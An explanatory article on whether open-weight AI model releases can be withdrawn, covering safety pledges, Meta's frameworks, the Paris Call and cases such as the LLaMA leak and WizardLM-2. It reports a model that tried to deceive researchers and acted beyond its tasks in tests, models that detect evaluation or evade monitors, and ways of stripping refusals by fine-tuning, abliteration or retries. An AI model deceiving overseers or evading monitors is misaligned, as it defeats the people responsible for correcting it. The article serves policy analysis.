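# Open-weight AI models and safety commitments: can a released model be withdrawn?

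## What does a developer give up by publishing a model's weights?

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT consists mostly of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let the public use these closed models through a website or programming interface. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Both kinds of developer have made safety commitments, which are promises about what they will do if a model proves dangerous. Many of these commitments assume the developer can still restrict the model or take it out of use.

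Suppose a developer discovers, a month after release, that its model can break into company networks by itself. If the model is closed, the developer can block the relevant requests, go back to an older version, or shut down the service while it works on a fix. If the weights are public, the developer can issue a warning and offer a corrected version, but it cannot delete the copies of the original that people have already made.

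A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer undo the release, as two OpenAI releases from 2025 show. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the change made the model flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began removing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could revert GPT-4o but had no way to reverse the release of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenAI knew this beforehand, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that attackers could retrain the released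 models for harm and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke anyone's access.

### What the download contains

Almost all of the expense of a model comes before release, and anyone who downloads the weights gets what the developer paid for. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models has 116.8 billion weights, and training it took 2.1 million hours of processing time on H100s, which are specialised AI chips. OpenAI then compressed most of the weights to 4.25 bits each, so the finished model is a 60.8-gibibyte file that runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

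Someone who has the file can run the model or train it further. Running the model, called inference, means using the weights to compute output text from input text. This needs no connection to the developer and doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model on new examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts, or a university on a language the developer neglected. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to stop refusing harmful requests. In each case the result is a derivative, a modified version that its maker can also publish.

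People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. As InfoQ (2024) summarised it, a system qualifies only if its developer supplies the complete code for processing the data and training the model, provides detailed information about the data, and lets anyone use, study, modify and share the system. The definition does not treat the data itself as source code; the Open Source Initiative argues that practitioners do not necessarily need the original data to modify a trained model. Most public models still fall short. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with code for running them but not for training them, and their licence is restrictive.

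A developer that publishes a model's weights but keeps its data and code secret gives up as much control over the copies as one that publishes everything, because the weights alone are enough to run and retrain the model. A strict licence does not physically prevent anyone from doing either.

In late 2026 most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese: Alibaba with its Qwen models, Moonshot AI with Kimi, DeepSeek, and Z.ai with GLM. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has more weights than any other open model, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). American developers include OpenAI and Thinking Machines, which published its first model, Inkling, in July, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). On some benchmarks the best open models match the scores of top closed models two to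 five months later, according to a Hugging Face survey covered in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

### The controls that end

When a model runs only on its developer's machines, every request has to pass through those machines, and most of the protections around closed models depend on this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, lists what a hosting developer can do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these powers over any copy that someone has downloaded. The table sets out the main powers lost.

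| Control | While only the developer runs the model | Once someone else holds a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing users | The developer can check identities and refuse customers | The holder decides who uses the copy, and can pass it on |
| Monitoring | The developer can inspect requests and answers for signs of abuse | The developer sees nothing unless whoever runs the copy reports it |
| Filtering | Separate programs screen what goes in and what comes out | The holder can leave those programs out |
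| Patching | One change on the server reaches every user | A fix reaches only the people who choose to install it |
| Banning | Closing an account cuts that user off | The developer has no account to close |
| Shutting down | The model stops for everyone | Only the developer's own service stops |

A released model keeps whatever the developer trained into its weights, chiefly the tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies this safety training as the one protection that still applies after release. The framework deserves some weight because Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its own GLM models, wrote it with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. Refusals can be weak protection even in an unmodified model. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking exercises,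 the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times. AISI's report on the tests, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes the developer's other options as permanently lost on release.

The table leaves out the companies that run open-weight models for paying customers, which can monitor and ban users as well as any closed developer can. These hosts matter more for larger models, which fewer people can run themselves. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Compressed as tightly as gpt-oss-120b, it would take up about 1.5 terabytes and need about nineteen 80-gigabyte processors just to hold the weights. Hardly anyone has that at home, so most users of the very largest models will probably rent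 access from a host. But by default a host has no obligation to the original developer, and a criminal group or government with its own machines does not need a host. Tse and colleagues add that weaker actors can benefit from stronger ones, because a professional team can strip the safeguards once and upload the result for ordinary users to download.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave what is still a useful account of how open models differ from closed ones. ("Foundation model" is their term for a large model that others adapt to many uses.) They named five properties:

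1. Broader access. The weights are available to the public or nearly so, and rules about who may have them are hard to enforce. Cost and expertise still keep some people out.
2. Greater customizability. Users can fine-tune the model, compress it or cut parts away, with far fewer limits than a closed developer sets.
3. Local adaptation and inference. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own hardware and never send its records to another company.
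4. Inability to rescind access. The developer and the download sites can stop further downloads, but existing copies go on working, and their holders can share them directly with each other.
5. Inability to monitor or moderate use. The developer does not see what people do with the model, though it may be able to arrange some oversight with companies that host it.

The two drawbacks on the list are hard to remove through engineering without also losing some of the three benefits, because they have the same causes. The developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines, which keeps the hospital's records private but also hides what a fraudster does. The developer also cannot turn the weights off, which is why a customer who builds a product on them can count on them.

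Kapoor and colleagues were mostly sympathetic to openness, and several worked at organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. They still called the release of weights irreversible without qualification. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, written weeks after the company published Inkling, does the same. People who disagree about nearly everything else in this debate agree that release is irreversible, but not on how much that should count.

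### Halt, withdrawal and recall

"Pulling" a model can refer to three acts with quite different effects. Halting a model means stopping its training or deciding not to release it. Withdrawing it means ending the developer's own supply, by closing its service or removing the download page. Recalling it means getting back or disabling the copies that other people already hold.

Withdrawing a closed model does everything a recall could do, because nobody outside the company has a copy. This may be why safety promises written with closed models in mind so rarely distinguish between the two. The developer of an open-weight model can halt as effectively as any other company until it uploads the files. After that, it can still withdraw the model at any time, but it can never recall the copies that others have downloaded.

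The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that published weights "cannot be recalled" and that no method exists for rolling back all the copies in circulation. More than 100 experts wrote this review of the evidence, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries. It makes no policy recommendations and does not conclude from this finding that developers should keep weights private.

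Bengio and colleagues regard removing a model from Hugging Face or GitHub as a significant barrier, because many casual wrongdoers will not go to the trouble of finding it elsewhere. Removal does little to stop a determined person once somebody has saved the files or uploaded them to another site. Chinese open-weight language models have passed 10 billion downloads, Xinhua reported, but the number of separate holders must be far smaller, since one company may download the same files hundreds of times. For recall, though, the number of holders hardly matters, because a single surviving copy is enough for the model to spread again.

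Derivatives make matters worse. Developers around the world have built more than 170,000 modified versions on Alibaba's Qwen models, by the Hugging Face count that 凤凰网 reported. If Alibaba found a dangerous flaw in a widely used Qwen model and published a repaired one, the makers of the derivatives would each have to notice, rebuild their own version on the new base and persuade their users to switch. Some would have moved on to other work long before. A model can also leave traces in models that contain none of its weights. Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the last phase of training Inkling, Axios reported, so even the deletion of every copy of Kimi K2.5 would not undo what Inkling learned from it. (Closed models have this last problem too, wherever customers keep the outputs and train on them.)

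A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them later if holding back turns out to have been a mistake. Once it publishes them, nobody can make that model closed again, even if the developer regrets the release. It can still keep its next model closed.

Developers canntake back published weights, but that alone does not settle whether they should publish. Thieves or careless staff could also let closed weights out, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025. Delay does irreversible harm too, since a clinic that goes without a useful model for a year does not get that year back when the developer finally publishes, and the gains from openness may be large. If equally dangerous models are already available to download, holding back one more may prevent very little. Irreversibility does make it more serious to misjudge a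 model's abilities at release, because later discoveries can no longer change who has the model.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as too dangerous at a somewhat lower level of ability than a closed one, because monitoring and restricted access reduce some of the risk from a closed model. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones, and a developer whose model is rated red before release suspends or postpones publication. If a model moves into the red zone after its weights are public, the response has to shift to what they call the ecosystem, which includes the sites that host copies, the companies that run them, and the people who must defend against their misuse. The developer can ask all of them for help, but it cannot compel them to act by changing something on its own servers.

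## What do voluntary safety pledges require after release?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the industry's best-known safety pledge, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous abilities trigger which protections and when the company will stop. The commitments are voluntary, and no regulator enforces them.

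The signatories agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They agreed to set thresholds, the levels of severe risk they would consider intolerable without adequate protections, and to explain how they chose those levels. Each framework should describe the protections that will keep a model below its thresholds and what the company will do if the model reaches one. If no protection is good enough, the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

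"Deploy" means something different for closed and open-weight developers. A company with a closed model deploys it for as long as it keeps the servers running, so a promise not to deploy a dangerous model applies throughout that time. A company that publishes weights does most of its deployment when it uploads the files. After that, the only deployment it can stop is its own hosted service, if it has one.

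The governments that drafted the text considered open release, at least briefly. In the security clause, signatories promise robust controls over unreleased weights, which is sensible because guarding a file that anyone can download is pointless. But no clause covers what a developer should do about weights it has already released. The signatories also promised to keep checking whether their protections are adequate and to add more as needed to keep risks below the thresholds. An open-weight developer can do the checking, but it can add protections only to its own service and to later versions of the model.

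Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the international review of AI safety research, said in Infosecurity Magazine that he welcomed the companies' commitments "to halt their models". Once the public is using a model, only a developer that has kept the model's weights private can halt it.

Several of the sixteen that signed in Seoul publish weights, including Meta, the French company Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi (which makes the Falcon models) and Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai. OpenAI and Google, better known for closed models, also signed and have published the weights of some smaller ones. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not among the sixteen. The UK government added more organisations to the list in February 2025, including NVIDIA, which sells AI chips and publishes the Nemotron models.

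These developers have a mixed record of publishing frameworks. Meta published one by the Paris deadline, and NVIDIA also has one. Z.ai co-wrote one with Concordia AI in 2026. Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute had published none when the deadline passed, so they had promised to respect thresholds they had not yet specified.

### Four ways to stop

A promise to "stop" if a model turns out to be dangerous can mean a halt (stopping its training or declining to release it), a withdrawal or a recall. The table shows who can carry out each of these four acts.

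| Act | Closed developer | Open-weight developer before upload | Open-weight developer after upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training | Yes | Yes | Yes, but anyone with a copy can go on training it |
| Decline to release | Yes | Yes | Too late for this model, possible for the next |
| Stop serving | Yes, and all use ends | Yes, if it already runs the model for customers | It can close its own service and download page, but other hosts and private copies carry on |
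| Recall copies | No outside copies exist, unless someone has stolen the weights | The same | No |

If a closed developer's weights leak, the last column of the table applies to it, even though it didn't choose to release them. This is why safety frameworks devote so much attention to guarding the files. Theft is comparable to publication in terms of control, because in both cases outsiders have a working copy that the company cannot switch off.

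### What open-weight developers have promised

Meta presented its first policy, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, as carrying out the Seoul commitments. The framework sorted models into three levels of risk, each with an instruction: "Stop" for critical risk, "Do not release" for high risk, and "Release" for moderate risk or below. A publisher of open weights can fully carry out the first two instructions, provided it does so before releasing the weights.

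In April 2026 Meta replaced that policy with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which changed "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta may now proceed at every level if it can show that its protections reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The new wording is looser in tone, and the promise now depends on a judgement about whether the protections work instead of a refusal to proceed. The framework is also stricter in one respect. A model now reaches the upper levels if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which covers many more models than the old requirement that it would "uniquely enable" one.

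When Meta published this policy, it said the policy applies to all its frontier releases, whether they are open, available through a controlled interface, or closed. Meta defines an open release as "releasing weights externally for open research and/or development" and tests a model more stringently before releasing it this way. For a closed model, Meta assumes an attacker who can only send requests, including ones worded to get past the model's refusals. For open weights, it also considers attackers who can retrain the model, and it trains the model on dangerous subjects itself to estimate how capable such attackers could make it.

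The policy commits Meta to holding back a model rated too risky for the planned kind of release, and it treats open publication as the riskier kind. In the cybersecurity tests, a model first gets ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking puzzles. If it solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high for that kind of release and will not go ahead until it has run harder tests, such as an attack on a realistic corporate network. Suppose a model solves 70% of the puzzles in every category as Meta would serve it, and 80% after extra training on hacking. Meta could offer the model through its own products immediately but would have to hold back the weights until it had run the harder tests.

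Meta is less clear about what would make a model with a high risk rating eligible for release again. It wants its protections to withstand the attacks that are realistic for each kind of release, which for open weights should include retraining. Read strictly, this would come close to the old "Do not release", since refusals are the main protection inside the weights and retraining can remove them. But the only pass mark Meta gives for biological weapons is a refusal score. In its example, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a standard set of requests, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical range of attacks. The example does not specify whether that range includes retraining. If it doesn't, a model could pass even though the first person to fine-tune it could remove its refusals. A 40% score would also let many attacks succeed, which a closed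 service can partly offset by banning the attackers.

The policy has much less to offer once the weights are out. Meta promises to:

- update its published safety report promptly if events change its view of a model's risk, for instance after a major incident;
- go on checking how well its protections work, and develop new ones;
- watch for malicious hacking "across our products", which leaves out everyone who runs a copy elsewhere;
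- maintain a programme for identifying and reporting incidents.

Meta also reserves the right to test existing models again when it revises the policy. The policy contains no promise to withdraw a released model and no discussion of recall. This gap affects closed models too, but Meta keeps the ability to withdraw those. Meta also writes that if a model reaches a danger threshold, protections "would be required throughout the model lifecycle". It cannot fully deliver this for open weights, because most of a published model's lifecycle takes place on other people's computers.

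Meta's treatment of "loss of control" has a similar gap. The company defines it as a situation in which humans can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Publishing weights doesn't meet the definition, because whoever runs each copy can still turn it off. But one of the two outcomes Meta tests for under this heading is losing the ability to monitor what an AI is doing. It tests whether a model can disable its monitors or hide from them. Someone who downloads the weights may never install a monitor, and the model would then go unmonitored even if it could do neither.

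Meta has since put an open model through its process, publishing Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. The model has 816 billion weights and runs on two high-end desktop computers. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, and found that it met the thresholds for release. Meta published detailed results in the model card that day but had yet to release the full evaluation report. This order would matter less for a closed model, because Meta could restrict it the same day if outside experts read the report and found a serious mistake. Meta could not reverse the release of Muse Spark Open.

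The October announcement refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", the third name for Meta's policy in twenty months, so the April wording may already be out of date. Anyone who wants to hold Meta to its promises about a published model has to work out which version of the policy applied when the model was released, and later revisions don't affect the copies already distributed.

NVIDIA's framework, the *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, does include options for responding to serious misuse after release, such as returning to an earlier version of the model or ending its availability. Both are sound remedies for a model that NVIDIA runs as a service. For downloaded Nemotron weights, they would amount to removing the files from NVIDIA's own pages and asking users to switch. The framework therefore covers the third act in the table, but for open models that act affects only the copies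 NVIDIA itself distributes.

In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance organised an industry pledge called the AI Safety Commitments. Seventeen companies signed at the start, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models (including by having people attack them), protect data, secure their infrastructure, be more open about their safety practices, and support research on advanced risks. Several of these measures would help an open-weight developer catch a problem before release. But the signatories did not agree on thresholds or promise to hold back a model that crossed one, so little in the pledge can be checked against the four acts. Alibaba and DeepSeek committed to less under this pledge than Meta did under the Seoul text.

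### Is it enough to keep the promise before release?

An open-weight developer can fairly reply to much of this that the Seoul commitments require companies to test a model, compare the results with a threshold, and hold back the model if it exceeds that threshold. A company that does this honestly has kept its word and has released no dangerous model that it would need to recall.

The reply works if the tests find every serious danger in time, and Meta's own policy gives several reasons to doubt that they will. Meta calls the evaluation of AI models a nascent science and accepts that it cannot anticipate every threat. It also lists as a separate danger models that can detect when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Such a model could pass the tests, and its dangerous capabilities could appear only after release.

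Models can also become more capable without any change to their weights, because users can connect them to new tools or write programs that split a hard job into steps the model can manage. Meta will publish a new safety report if it adds tools that materially increase a released model's abilities in a dangerous field. With open weights, however, other people can add such tools without having to publish a report. Meta tries to allow for this by testing models with the tools available at the time, but it cannot test them with tools that don't exist yet.

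The harm from a danger that safety tests miss depends partly on how long misuse continues. As a rough model, the expected harm is *m* × *h* × *t*, where *m* is the chance that the tests miss a danger, *h* is the harm that misuse then does each month, and *t* is the number of months it continues. If the developer of a closed model notices the problem after one month and shuts the model down, *t* is 1. If the weights are public, misuse continues until defences improve or attackers move to something better, which might take two years, making *t* 24. To keep the expected harm the same, the open-weight developer's tests would have to miss dangers only one twenty-fourth as often.

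The numbers are invented, and the real gap could be far smaller. A closed developer might take a year to notice a problem, or might notice it and leave a profitable model running. Defenders might adapt quickly to a public model, partly because they can study it. Still, the example shows that testing as carefully as closed developers do isn't a full answer. A company that cannot correct its mistakes needs either better tests or a wider margin below its thresholds.

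A developer of open weights also has to make any decision to withhold a model in the days or weeks before release, when delay would most hurt its competitive position, while a closed developer can still withdraw a model after launch. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, describes this competition in the week of Meta's October release. Mistral and the American start-up Reflection announced their new models' scores, and Meta published the weights of a stronger model before either company had released theirs. Lambert does not suggest that Meta hurried its safety tests.

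Public announcements add to the pressure to release a model. Two months earlier, Meta had committed to opening the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model (Fortune, 2026). A bad test result in September would have forced it to break that commitment to keep its safety pledge. Meta could have done so, and there is no sign that it ever faced the choice. Still, a promise to publish a model if it proves safe is easier to keep than an unconditional promise to publish.

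### Closed developers can change their promises too

A closed developer can still abandon its pledges. Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed, had committed to pausing unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Some companies' frameworks also let them relax protections if a rival releases something dangerous first. The Seoul signatories allowed for such changes from the beginning, noting that their approaches might evolve and promising only to explain their reasons publicly. American AI executives signed a further accord after a White House meeting in September 2026. It was described as "morally binding" in Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026), and the same description fits nearly every pledge discussed here.

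So it would be a mistake to compare an open-weight developer's actual behaviour with a closed developer's ideal behaviour. A company's power to shut down a model gives the public little protection if the company has no intention of using that power.

Anthropic can still switch off any of its models after a safety pledge ends. A new chief executive or a government could order it to, and customers and staff could demand it after a disaster. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't stop others from running the model, whatever it intends and whatever legal power a government has over it. So the exact text of a pledge matters less for a published model than for the next one, which the developer can still delay.

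### What the Paris Call adds

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which France published on 9 November 2026, is the newest of these pledges and the first to mention open weights and shutdown in the same list of commitments. Published lists of signatories differ because governments and companies could still join. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from a day later, lists nine of each. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

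Developers that signed promise to build mechanisms to "shut down model operations within their control", including during training and when staff use a model internally. An open-weight developer can keep this promise because it covers only operations "within their control". Mistral can stop a training run or close its own service, but it doesn't control copies on other people's machines, so the clause doesn't cover them. The clause is clearer about this limit than a general promise to stop would be, but a company could comply fully while one of its own dangerous models circulated freely.

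For copies outside their control, the signatories acknowledge the risk that people will remove or get around a model's safeguards. They name abliteration, a way of editing weights so that the model stops refusing requests, and accept that it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. This is more direct than anything in the Seoul text. But the signatories use "commit" for shutdown and only "acknowledge" for the removal of safeguards, which leaves each company free to decide what addressing the risk involves, or whether it has already done enough.

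Hugging Face may be the most useful signatory, since a developer that wanted to withdraw an open model would probably need its help. The signatories affirm that everyone involved in AI is responsible according to their role, but the detailed duties fall on policymakers and developers of frontier models. The text sets no specific duties for sites that store weights, such as taking down a model at its developer's request or warning people who have downloaded it.

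Many of the most important open-weight companies have not joined: Meta, NVIDIA, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are on neither list. Signatories that have published weights include Mistral, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere and the German image-model company Black Forest Labs. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks teeth. The text supports this complaint, since it contains no penalties and leaves common testing standards to future work.

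The Call's section on warnings is its most useful part after an open release. When nobody can recall a model, it helps if hospitals, banks and software companies hear quickly about a new danger and can protect themselves. The signatories describe rapid alert systems as essential and say they are committed to early warning. They are more cautious about the practical arrangements. They see value in sharing timely information about serious incidents and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they set no date for deciding.

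## What happens when someone tries to withdraw a released model?

Anthropic released two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026 and switched both off for every customer on 12 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

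The directive did not apply to Americans, but it took effect immediately. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It could do this at once because it controlled access to the service that handled every request, including requests from customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. By Anthropic's account, it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. No customer had a copy, so the company did not have to find any of them or ask them to delete anything. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow flaw, and the withdrawal was as complete as a recall.

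The flaw let users bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models and found that some could do them too, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the government had cut off one source of an ability that people could still get by running a downloaded model on their own machines.

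During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. It reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after suspending it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. If Fable 5's weights had been open, users could have run the model without the new classifier.

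Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but complied because the law required it. The episode is therefore good evidence that a closed developer can withdraw a model within hours, but much weaker evidence that it would do so voluntarily.

### A halt before release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to press reports summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The timing was awkward for OpenAI because its annual developer conference opened a day later (Deccan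 Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*).

This halt resembled an earlier one at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of an open-weight model over safety in July 2025. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights the following month.

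Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but he wanted independent oversight so that such choices do not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

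Barez's worry about who decides, and on what evidence, applies more strongly to open weights, because a developer can't switch off copies that others have downloaded. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 by mistake, it could have switched the model off later, as Fortune (2026) reports it had recently done with an unreleased model that played a key part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face.

### LLaMA, WizardLM-2 and Gemma

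On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model, in four versions with 7 to 65 billion weights, only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. BitTorrent passes files directly between users' computers, so there was no central host Meta could ask to delete them. Users soon put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face as well.

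On 20 March, a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about a repository, or project folder, called llama-dl. The complaint also covered the repository's forks, which are copies made by other GitHub users, on the grounds that most or all of them infringed to the same extent. GitHub accepted this and acted against all 403 repositories in the network (Meta, 2023). Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights. Meta meanwhile stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers and told Vice, for *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, that some people had tried to get around the approval process.

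Deleting repositories did not affect the torrent. In a letter that June from the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained that LLaMA was available to "anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". They asked Meta what it had done to limit the damage and requested copies of any takedown notices. By then, researchers at Stanford had built a chatbot, Alpaca, from LLaMA and taken it down, partly because it gave people incorrect information, but this had no effect on LLaMA itself.

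In April 2024, Microsoft researchers deliberately made WizardLM-2 public, unlike LLaMA, which was leaked by people who had promised not to share it. The researchers deleted the model after a few hours because they had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing required before release, 404 Media reported. (Toxicity tests check how readily a model produces abusive or hateful text.) Several people who had already downloaded the files uploaded them again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

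OctoAI, a company that ran open-weight models for customers, was also serving WizardLM-2. It had launched the model at almost the same time as Microsoft was withdrawing it. OctoAI listed it as an experimental model called "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", because Microsoft had made WizardLM-2 by fine-tuning Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B. OctoAI then published its own toxicity tests.

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because it had skipped a check, not because it had found a problem with the model. It could still run the test, but people who had saved the model would keep their copies however bad the results were. OctoAI's tests at least gave its customers some basis for judging the model, and a host that tests the models it serves is a useful safeguard when a developer makes a mistake.

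Google's removal of Gemma, its family of small open-weight models, in late 2025 was much narrower. Fortune (2025) reported that Google took Gemma out of AI Studio, a website where people can try Google's models in a browser, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented sexual assault allegations against her. In a statement quoted by WTMA, a South Carolina radio station, Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there and that it had never intended the model as a consumer tool. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, according to a news report reissued by Blackburn's office (2025).

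Anyone who had downloaded Gemma could also keep running it, including the version that had generated the false allegations. Closing the AI Studio page was a sensible step if Google's aim was to stop ordinary users from mistaking Gemma for a reference work. On 21 November, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive again, complaining that the company had not meaningfully responded to her concerns, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025).

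The problems in these three cases were fairly mild: a leak, a missed test and a model that made things up. Nobody had found that LLaMA could help build a weapon, and no developer asked every download site and host to act together. A more dangerous model would probably prompt a more serious effort, so the cases may understate what a withdrawal could achieve. They do show that a developer has little time to act, since WizardLM-2 spread beyond Microsoft's control within a few hours.

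### Deleting the page and ending the licence

The quickest step is to delete the download page, which the developer can do alone in minutes. This stops people who have not yet downloaded the model and will not look for a copy elsewhere. It works best for a model that few people have noticed, or one so large that copying it takes hours.

Ending a model's licence should also affect people who already have the files, because the licence binds them too, but for most models this is hardly possible. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of 500 leading models use permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 and MIT. The Apache licence grants perpetual, irrevocable rights to copy and modify the work, and the paper argues that its wording doesn't allow limits on what people use a model for. Another 17.8% of the models have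 custom licences with rules on acceptable use, as Meta's Llama models do, and Google's Gemma models, at 3.4%, come with a separate use policy.

Rules of this kind let a developer act against someone who breaks them, but not necessarily cancel everyone's licence because it has discovered a flaw in the model. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), developers are also unsure what the rules are worth, since nobody has standardised them or tested them in court. Some developers have changed their minds about using them. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but published R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions. Stability AI moved its image model, Stable Diffusion, from a restricted licence to an open-source one and back again.

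Even a well-drafted licence mainly restrains people who care about the law. Banks and most other large companies would stop using a model if their lawyers found that its licence had ended, but a fraudster would not. Kapoor and colleagues likewise point out that use restrictions in general are hard to enforce and easy for malicious actors to ignore.

### How restrictions disappear from derivatives

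A developer that wants to enforce a licence also has to deal with users who have never seen it. They may have downloaded a derivative of a derivative from a stranger who attached different terms.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 2 million models on Hugging Face and counted how often a fine-tuned or merged model had a different licence from the model it came from. Licences tended to drift from commercial terms towards permissive and copyleft ones, even where the original licence probably forbade the change. (Copyleft licences let people modify a work as long as they share the result on the same terms.) Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, which restricts uses such as making pornography. Derivatives also tended to have shorter descriptions, and more of these were automatically generated,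 so a warning in the original description could easily disappear along with the licence.

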